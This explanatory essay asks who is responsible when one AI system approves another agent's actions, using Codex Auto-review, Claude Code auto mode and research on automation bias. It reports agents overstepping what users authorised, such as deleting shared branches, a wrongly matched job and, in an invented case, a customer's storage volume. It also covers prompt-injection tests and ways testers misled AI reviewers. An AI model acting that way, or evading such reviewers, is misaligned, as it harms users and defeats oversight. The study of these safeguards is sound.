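# Who is responsible when one AI system approves another's action

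## How one AI system comes to approve another's action

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling on other software. Some of those actions can do irreversible damage, so agents usually have an approval step, in which the agent describes what it is about to do and waits for permission. Until recently, a person nearly always gave that permission. In 2026 the makers of several widely used agents assigned that job to a second AI system, which allows or blocks the action, often without any person seeing the request.

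The proposer is the agent that asks for approval, and the approver is the system or person whose approval it needs. The deployer is the organization that puts both to work. The principal is the person or company on whose behalf, and under whose authority, the action takes place. The deployer and principal are often the same company. The proposer already holds authority from whoever gave it the task, so an AI approver's permission is an additional one, called a re-authorization. The person who gave the task may never learn of it.

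Coding agents are the best place to see how this works, because their makers have published the details.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox, which limits the folders it can write to and whether it can reach the network. Anything beyond those limits used to need the user's approval, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how users got around the interruptions. Some switched to a mode called Full Access, which removes the limits. A sizable minority inside OpenAI had written rules that allowed every command beginning with the word "python", which is close to removing the limits. Others approved commands without fully understanding the consequences. In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, which has a separate agent decide whether to approve these actions instead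 of the user.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes how Codex gets an action approved. Codex works in a sandbox and requests approval before taking a step outside it, such as writing to a folder beyond its limits or reaching a blocked network address. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a reviewer agent, which returns a decision and a rationale. The action runs if the reviewer approves it. If not, Codex receives the rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. The instruction also forbids using a workaround to reach the same result.

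The reviewer is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. Trębacz and colleagues say they keep the roles separate because OpenAI optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer has no such task. It receives the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It does not see the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

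The reviewer weighs the likely damage from an action against what the user wanted. OpenAI (2026), describing how the company runs Codex internally, says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and also high-risk ones if the user has sufficiently authorized them. The reviewer follows a written policy when judging whether authorization is sufficient, and a company can replace part of that policy with its own.

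People re-enter the process at only a few points. Codex may stop and ask the user after a denial. If the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or ten of the last fifty within one turn (the work Codex does in response to one message), the software aborts the turn. A user can also look up a denied action and approve it for a single retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which treats the user's approval as context and can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users authorize that kind of action. In those cases the reviewer's refusal overrides the user's approval, and whoever wrote the policy has effectively made the decision.

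In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI stayed in the sandbox and did not go to Auto-review. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have had to wait for a person. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which accurately describes the settings. Turning the feature on does not add writable folders, open network access or weaken protected paths, and the same actions need approval as before.

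Replacing manual approval with the reviewer leaves the agent's permissions unchanged but moves the human decision to an earlier and much more general point. Under manual approval, an action outside the sandbox went ahead only if a person agreed to it or had written a rule that covered it. In the snapshot, 713 actions went ahead because the reviewer approved them. The reviewer has no authority of its own to give. It uses authority that somebody handed over in advance by switching the feature on, without knowing which requests would come.

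### Claude Code auto mode

In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that earlier decision can be as small as leaving a default setting unchanged. Manual mode asks the user before most file edits, shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network connections. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. An October update extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans and said Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached them. Anthropic's current documentation lists auto mode as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, except for organizations that have applied its configuration for HIPAA, the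 US health-privacy law. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that users approved 97% of prompts and, in a controlled test, missed most of the dangerous ones.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, chose the opposite default. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an AI reviewer that can approve proposed changes to shared code, but only after an administrator deliberately authorizes it. Claude Code's default rules are stricter on this point, because the classifier blocks Claude from merging a change that no human has approved.

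Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. Rules written by the user or an administrator come first, and they can allow an action, forbid it, or require the software to ask a person. Next, the software allows most read-only actions and most edits in the working folder without review. Nearly everything else, in practice mainly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier. When auto mode starts, the software also suspends very broad permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip review.

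Anthropic gives its classifier less to read than OpenAI gives its reviewer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account Anthropic published in March 2026, explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or its tools' outputs. The current version also includes the project's file of standing instructions and leaves out read-only lookups. Removing the prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier with claims such as "this target is definitely agent-owned", and removing the tool outputs prevents hostile text on a web page from reaching the classifier directly. When Anthropic included both, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

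The drawback is that if the user never named a target, such as "job abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the name in a query result or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can read the query result, but it also reads the agent's account of what it is doing. Neither approver routinely examines what the action would destroy. Claude Code makes one exception. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the software checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier.

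The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. The classifier reasons through the case at length only if the filter flags the action. This second stage allows many harmless actions that the filter flagged, but it also lets a few more harmful ones through.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, often just the name of the rule the action broke, and looks for another way. The user is notified and can approve the action for a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action does not run. In sessions that run as background jobs with no one to prompt, according to Anthropic, an action that reaches the limit does not run, but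 the agent carries on working. A deployer who relies on a person to step in after repeated refusals therefore needs to know whether its sessions have someone to prompt.

Users can also influence the approver, a classifier, through what they write to the agent. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions. That protection can be lost in a long session, because the software condenses old conversation to save space and may drop the message. Permission given in conversation has to be specific. Telling Claude it can force-push, which means overwriting a project's shared history, doesn't authorize the action unless the user names the branch. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so an unclear instruction may still be unclear when Claude requests approval.

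Delegation makes it even harder to tell who authorized an action. Claude can pass part of a job to a subagent, a helper that works on its own. Claude's instruction appears in the subagent's transcript where a user's message would, so the task looks fully authorized even if no user asked for it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task when Claude hands it over, then each action the subagent takes, then the finished work. At the last check, the classifier can only attach a warning.

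### The running example

OpenAI makes both the proposer and the approver in Codex, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. Other products involve a second company. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an approver for Amazon's coding agent that currently runs on an Anthropic model. It approves actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it cannot decide. If it wrongly approves an action, the question of responsibility involves at least two companies, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as the customer who switched the feature on.

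The following invented case has the same structure, and later sections return to it. A company tells a maintenance agent built by Vendor A to clear unused storage. The agent finds a storage volume, a block of space that computers treat as a disk, and proposes deleting it as unused. A reviewer built by Vendor B receives the request and a summary, but not the volume's contents. The reviewer approves, and the agent deletes the volume, destroying a customer's records and causing a loss of $1,000,000. The company is the deployer, and it is also the principal because the agent was doing the company's work on its instruction.

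Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes similar cases. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest name. Anthropic's classifier also missed 17% of a small set of real actions of this kind. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged the user's consent. It found what the company calls "approval-shaped evidence" and did not check whether the user's words covered so drastic an action. "Clear unused storage" is the same kind of evidence. It authorizes deleting this volume only if the volume is unused, and the reviewer had only the request and the summary to judge that from.

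Vendor B's reviewer could have worked differently. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the deletion of a data-holding resource that the agent did not create in the session and the user did not name. If the company had not named the volume, that rule would have blocked the request without anyone inspecting the volume's contents. OpenAI's reviewer could in principle have run a read-only check. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that a business runs on). An identifiable person or company could have made each of these choices before the deletion.

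### What it means to be responsible

Causal responsibility is about what made the harm happen. Both AI systems have it here, because the records would still exist if one had not proposed the action or the other had not approved it. The company's vague instruction was also a cause, as was the decision to send the reviewer a summary, whoever made that decision.

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, and on most accounts it requires some understanding of what one is doing and some ability to do otherwise. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system could ever meet that standard. The customer doesn't have to wait for them to settle the question, because some of the decisions people made leading up to this loss may have been careless whether or not the reviewer can be blamed.

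Legal responsibility, or liability, determines whom a court will order to pay for the loss or change their conduct. It has to rest with a person or an organization such as a company, because courts give judgment only against parties the law recognizes. The AI reviewer's approval can therefore explain the loss without giving the customer anyone to sue. An AI system has no property or insurance, so a judgment against it would pay the customer nothing. It would also do little to prevent the next loss. Liability is partly meant to give people a reason to take care, and the people who can do so here are those who build the reviewer, decide what it receives, and choose which deletions it may approve.

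### Two rival answers

One answer is that the approval concentrates responsibility. Before there was an approver, the decision to delete was spread across a loose instruction, the agent's training and the company's settings. An approval is a specific event with a time, a request, a policy and a result, and it comes from a system that a vendor built. Vendor B supplied its product to stop bad actions, and the company relied on it in place of a person. The approval is therefore a good starting point for anyone looking for a party to answer for the loss.

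The opposing answer is that the approval launders responsibility, meaning that it makes an action look checked while leaving no one answerable for it. Vendor A can point out that a reviewer it did not build approved the action. Vendor B can reply that its reviewer assessed what it received, which did not include the contents. The company can add that it paid for a check on the agent when it could have run the agent alone, and the employee who gave the instruction never saw the request. All of this may be true, and none of it requires bad faith. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, is enough if the company's staff stop looking at deletions because a reviewer exists, while the reviewer's designers assume that the proposer has already looked.

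Both answers fit the facts of the example, so the existence of an approval cannot decide between them. It is more useful to compare the example with the same loss and no reviewer. The company's own agent would have deleted a customer's records on a loose instruction, and the customer would have a claim against the company first and perhaps also against Vendor A. If adding the reviewer preserves those claims and either lets the customer pursue Vendor B too or makes it easier to show who failed, then the approval has concentrated responsibility. If it gives the company and Vendor A a defence they would otherwise have lacked, and Vendor B has a defence of its own, the extra check leaves the customer worse off.

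## Whether a human approver was a real check

Suppose the company in the running example had asked an employee to approve the maintenance agent's requests, instead of buying Vendor B's reviewer. The employee approves a request to delete a storage volume, and the customer's records are gone. The approval was a real check only if the employee was likely to notice a bad request and able to refuse it. If not, an investigator can learn little about who failed from the name in the log, even though the case may seem much clearer than the one with two AI systems because a named person agreed to the deletion. This also affects how we should judge the AI reviewer, since a company that replaces a person who approves almost everything loses less protection than it might seem to.

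### How people supervise machines

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two mistakes that people make with automated aids. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's advice without checking it, or despite better evidence against it.

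*Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka and two colleagues also published in 1999. Eighty students flew simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

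The aid still helped overall. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A person with an automated aid can therefore do better on average but much worse on the few occasions when the aid is wrong, and those occasions are the most likely to lead to a claim for damages.

An employee who approves an agent's bad request makes something close to a commission error. Students who said in a questionnaire after the flights that the aid let them off-load responsibility had made more errors of both kinds. They may have checked less because they thought checking was the aid's job, but the correlation can't prove it.

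Most of the obvious remedies failed in the report's second experiment. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Neither a partner nor the word reduced commission or omission errors, and neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but made no difference to omission errors. Although these were students in a simulator, the results are relevant to a company considering a second human approver or a warning label after an incident.

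One argument for naming an approver is that people take more care when they have to answer for the result. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested this with pilots trained on computerized cockpits. Making pilots accountable in the experiment had no significant effect on their performance, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. In a later experiment, reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. So accountability can help, but its effect seems to depend on what people think they are accountable for. An approver whose manager mainly notices delays may not become more careful about deletions.

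Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. Even an approver's honest memory of what they checked is therefore weak evidence after a loss, so an investigator needs a record of what was on the screen.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. (Skitka's result on commission errors suggests that training can at least reduce it.) Their main explanation is that people with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. Most people who use an AI agent are in this position, since the point of using one is to be free to do something else.

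A recent trial suggests that learning about AI's faults is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest. Their average includes the three cases with unaltered advice, so the drop on the other three was probably larger.

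### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In 2026 Anthropic ran a test much closer to the job of approving an agent's actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

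The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 commands. Requiring approval from both auto mode's classifier and the tester would still have let 110 through, so the person would have added very little. Adding the classifier to the tester's review, however, would have cut the misses from 910 to 110. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful. This suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands.

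This calculation combines two separate sets of decisions, because Anthropic did not test the person and the classifier in sequence. A person who saw only the few requests a classifier had not filtered out might read each one more carefully, or might assume that the classifier had already checked them, as some of Skitka's students seem to have assumed about their aid.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) offers some evidence on what happens when a model screens actions before a person reviews them. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. For one group, a model allowed some actions and passed the others to the participant. It passed on all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved them 46.1% of the time. A group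 that decided on every action without the model approved the overreaching ones 40.3% of the time.

A third group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance. They could have banned whole categories of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests that reached them. Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. But 12 of the 34 people who decided on every action also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

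Anthropic's figures also have limits. The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. The study also gives no false-alarm rate (the share of sound proposals an approver rejects) for either side, and an approver that blocked everything would have caught every harmful proposal. Even so, the commands were clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, so difficult cases can't easily explain a miss rate (the share of harmful proposals an approver lets through) of 86%.

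The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of this drop may be because people who click through quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. But if frequent prompts do make people less careful, some of the responsibility for a mistake late in a session belongs to whoever decided how often the software would prompt them.

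The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they do read some requests. But the two figures measure different things. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they see a danger, and a sensible plan can still lead to a harmful command. In the running example, "Delete unused volumes" would probably have passed as a plan.

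Many approvals that appear under a user's name may not involve a decision about the particular action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anyone investigating a loss should therefore find out whether the person approved that action or had earlier approved a whole class of actions.

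### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how such an approver can be blamed after an accident. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009. EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, notes in its summary that blame can shift this way by accident or on purpose.

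The employee who approved the deletion would be in this position if the prompt had shown only a volume number and the word "unused". Investigators could find the click and stop there. The employee would then appear responsible, while the company that designed the approval step and the vendor whose agent described the volume as unused would escape attention. This is still responsibility laundering, even though someone is blamed, because the customer does not learn who could have prevented the loss.

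One objection is that a named person must still be responsible for the agent. In September 2026 Elizabeth Renieris and three co-authors, writing for MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group, advised companies to "Name a human accountable for every decision". According to *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), their reason is that regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible and will not accept "the AI agent" as an answer. They have a point, because if nobody at the company is responsible for the approval step, the customer's complaint may go back and forth between the company and its vendors. A person who is responsible may also take more care, as the accountability experiment from 2000 suggests.

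The objection is right about the need for an owner, but it leaves open who that should be. Under the same advice, companies should also govern the whole system, including its developers and the business that deploys it. A good owner would be the manager who decides what the prompts show, how many one employee handles, and which deletions the agent may propose. That manager can explain the loss and change the approval step afterwards. The employee who clicks can usually do neither, and naming the employee as owner would recreate the problem Elish describes.

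### Could this person have refused?

Information, time, competence and power all affect whether a human approver could realistically have refused. An investigator can ask whether the approver had each one and, if not, who could have supplied it.

Whether a human approver was a real check depends partly on whether the request showed what the action would do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. With a conventional prompt, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.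 The rate fell to 32.5% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% when it also used those facts to state the consequence.

Most of that improvement came from adding information. The extra gain from organizing it is uncertain, because the study was small and exploratory. People also rejected more of the sound requests with the fullest version of the prompt, 14.2%, up from 8.3%. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would be very unusual in normal work, so approvers who rarely see a dangerous request may do worse than these volunteers.

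Poor information also contributes to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In the storage volume case, the request did not show that the volume held a customer's records. If the company or a vendor could have shown this but did not, the failure began before the employee saw the request.

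Even a good prompt only helps someone who has time to read it. The median decision in the study by Hossain and colleagues took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest one. At the slower pace, 200 prompts would take almost two hours. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who face hundreds of prompts per session and switch to approving everything automatically, which played a part in 80 of the reports. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) monitored agents more or less closely depending on time, fatigue, trust and how risky the task felt. An investigator should therefore ask how many requests the person had already answered that day, how long this one stayed open, and what other work the person was supposed to be doing.

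A competent approver can recognize the danger without the agent's help. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a lot, but even they were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. A company that gives the approval job to someone who does not know which systems use a storage volume can hardly expect that person to catch a mistake in the agent's description of it. The company decides whom to choose as approver and whether to train them.

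An approver's power depends on what would have happened if they had said no. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for emissions figures from company reports. They accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged, and bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Approval prompts often make refusing more work too, since approving takes one click while refusing can mean finding another way to do the job and explaining the delay.

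Pressure at work can make refusing even harder. SmarterArticles describes interviews that Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee conducted with 16 workers who use AI systems in healthcare, finance and management. One said that departing from the system's output "feels like the decision that needs defending". In some of these jobs the system made the decision and the worker only explained it to the customer, so the worker had no chance to refuse it. The employee in the storage example did have a button, but an investigator would want to know whether the employee could have held up the deletion until someone confirmed what was on the volume, and how managers had treated the last person who delayed one.

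## Whether an AI approver was a real check

Whether Vendor B's reviewer was a real check on the deletion in the running example depends on how many harmful requests it usually catches, what information it had, and whether it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it was checking. The approval rate, which is the easiest figure for a vendor to produce, shows none of these. An AI approver does not tire after 200 prompts, and Anthropic's classifier did much better than the 1,053 testers, but the testers approved almost everything, so doing better than they did is not enough to make a reviewer a real check.

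### What an approval rate leaves out

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 requests it reviewed, or 99.0%. Trębacz and colleagues also give a rate of 99.93%, which counts the actions that stayed inside the sandbox as approved. Both figures measure how rarely Auto-review blocks an action. To know how many harmful actions it approved, we would need to know how many harmful requests it received and what share it caught.

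Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 10,000 requests that reach an approver are harmful. An approver with the approval rate in OpenAI's snapshot would deny 97 of the 10,000, but those 97 could include all, some or none of the harmful requests.

| Approver | Harmful requests denied | Sound requests denied | Approval rate | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 50 | 47 | 99.0% | 0 |
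| Catches 90.3% of them | 45 | 52 | 99.0% | 5 |
| Catches none | 0 | 97 | 99.0% | 50 |

The middle row uses a result from OpenAI's tests, in which Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases where an agent went further than the user wanted. On these assumptions, a company whose agents send 2,000 requests a day would approve about one harmful request a day, compared with ten if it approved everything, so it should still expect losses.

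The 90.3% figure comes from invented cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous ones to test on. Trębacz and colleagues report a higher catch rate, 99.3%, for cases in which hostile text had taken over the agent, but including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%. OpenAI says the reviewer judged most of the extra misses not serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer. The 90.2% figure is still the better starting point for someone investigating a deleted storage volume.

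OpenAI's test of sound requests has a different weakness, because it treats users' approvals as correct. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had already approved, but if some of those users approved without understanding the request, some of Auto-review's denials may have been correct. OpenAI also warns that its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it does not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

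Anthropic gives more useful figures for Claude Code's classifier, reporting both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' real work. It missed 17% of harmful actions, but that figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. At these rates, the classifier would approve 99.2% of the same 10,000 imaginary requests, including eight or nine harmful ones. Its approval rate would be slightly higher than Auto-review's, with nearly twice as many harmful approvals. This comparison shows that the approval rate would not reveal whether OpenAI's approver was better. It does not show that OpenAI's approver is better, because the two companies used different test cases.

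A low rate of successful attacks may have little to do with the approver. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test both products by hiding malicious instructions in material the agents read. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with no approval step and 5.83% with Auto-review, which OpenAI has since updated. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Anthropic models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded without auto mode, so nearly all of the protection in that test came from the proposer.

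### Harm in real sessions

Test cases can't show how much harm an approver prevents in ordinary work. Anthropic tried to measure this by comparing real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, which is close to the loss in the running example. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

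These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action.

The comparison could therefore mislead if the pipeline flags one kind of session more readily than the other. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions, even though the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm is lower in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and those with riskier work may prefer manual approval. The grader was also a model, so it may have missed some of the same harm that the classifier did. The study is decent evidence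 that auto mode does no worse than typical manual approval, but weaker evidence about the size of the difference.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

An approver that rejects more harmful requests may be better at recognizing them, or it may just reject more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the approver tells harmful requests from sound ones. The decision criterion, written c, measures how much evidence of a problem it needs before it rejects. If H is the share of harmful requests that the approver rejects and F is its false-alarm rate, then

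d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative c means the approver leans towards rejecting, and a positive c means it leans towards approving.

Adding a second stage to Claude Code's classifier made it better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, but also much more inclined to approve. According to Anthropic, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.9 and a c close to zero. With the second stage, those rates became 17% and 0.4%, so d′ rises to about 3.6 and c to about 0.85. The full classifier therefore misses more than twice as many harmful actions as the filter alone. Anthropic chose this balance to spare users interruptions. If the filter flags an action but the second stage approves it and it causes a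 loss, that choice may be part of the explanation.

What the approver reads can also move its criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models check restaurant recommendations. Each of the 19 tasks included a user's requirements, several restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews, and a recommendation that either met every requirement or broke one. The researchers varied the proposer's account of how it had reached its answer. Some versions omitted the account, and in the most elaborate one the proposer claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the recommendation broke. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described.

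Across 4,551 judgments, the AI reviewers rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account, and nearly always named the right fault. With longer accounts, however, they also rejected more of the good recommendations. When the excerpts did not name the restaurant, the share of good recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one. Their ability to tell good recommendations from bad changed little, but they became more inclined to reject.

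Most of that increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3-Next, the worst affected, went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%, and it was almost as confident in its wrong rejections as in its correct acceptances. Two versions of Claude Opus started lower and rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. Naming the restaurant beside each excerpt reduced wrong rejections in all five models, but the three open-weight ones still rejected more good recommendations as the account grew.

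More rejections may be worthwhile if a miss is expensive enough. When the excerpts did not name the restaurant, the detailed account cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero. If 5 in every 1,000 requests were harmful, that would prevent 0.07 misses and add about 209 needless rejections per 1,000 requests, so a miss would have to cost roughly 3,000 times as much as a needless rejection. Most of an agent's daily actions would not meet that threshold, but a deletion that cost $1,000,000 would if each needless rejection cost less than about $330.

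Whenever a recommendation was bad, Chen and colleagues gave the reviewers the evidence that showed it. Vendor B's reviewer had only a request and a summary, so we can infer little about it from the near-perfect detection in this experiment. Claude Code's classifier did worse when it could read the agent's prose and tool outputs. Perhaps a long account makes reviewers suspicious when they have evidence to check it against, but they treat it as evidence when they have none.

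### When the approver can change the decision

Auto-review and Claude Code's classifier can only allow an action or block it. A reviewer that can also substitute its own decision may turn a good proposal into a bad one. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how often this happens with two small open-weight models. Each of 96 tasks offered seven policies. The rules were to reject any policy whose result was too bad for one member of a group, then choose the best remaining policy for the group as a whole. When the reviewer's recommendation automatically became the final decision, each model replaced 85 of the 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

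Ali then applied a stricter rule to the same reviews. A change took effect only if the reviewer supplied a record showing that the proposal broke the first rule and the replacement did not, and ordinary software confirmed the record against the data. The stricter rule spoiled no correct proposals and corrected just as many violations. It also blocked any improvement to a proposal that was acceptable but not the best. In the policy tasks it blocked only two improvements for one model and six for the other, but in a second set of 96 tasks, about choosing public projects, it blocked 49 and 84.

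Ali also gave the reviewers an explicit choice to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate. One model kept all 48 correct proposals and the other replaced them all. Neither escalated any case in 288 reviews. Because the option to escalate may make no difference, a deployer should ask how often a reviewer uses it.

In the storage example, a rule like Ali's would have to put the burden of proof on the agent instead of the reviewer. If Vendor B's reviewer could block a deletion only by proving that the volume was in use, it would have had to approve this one, because it could not see the contents. A rule requiring the agent to prove that the volume was unused would have stopped the deletion. Ali's rule favors the original proposal, which makes sense when the main danger is needless interference by the reviewer. When the proposed action is irreversible, it is usually safer to favor leaving things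 as they are.

### Whether the approver gives way

An agent can ask again after a refusal. Approving the new request may be right if it contains a new fact, but if the agent only argues the same case again, a real check should result in another refusal.

Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, ran a similar test in auditing. AI agents played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated an item in a client's accounts, such as the allowance for unpaid debts. Each agent then received a message saying that someone considered the estimate too high or too low, with no reason or new evidence. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and reasoning level.

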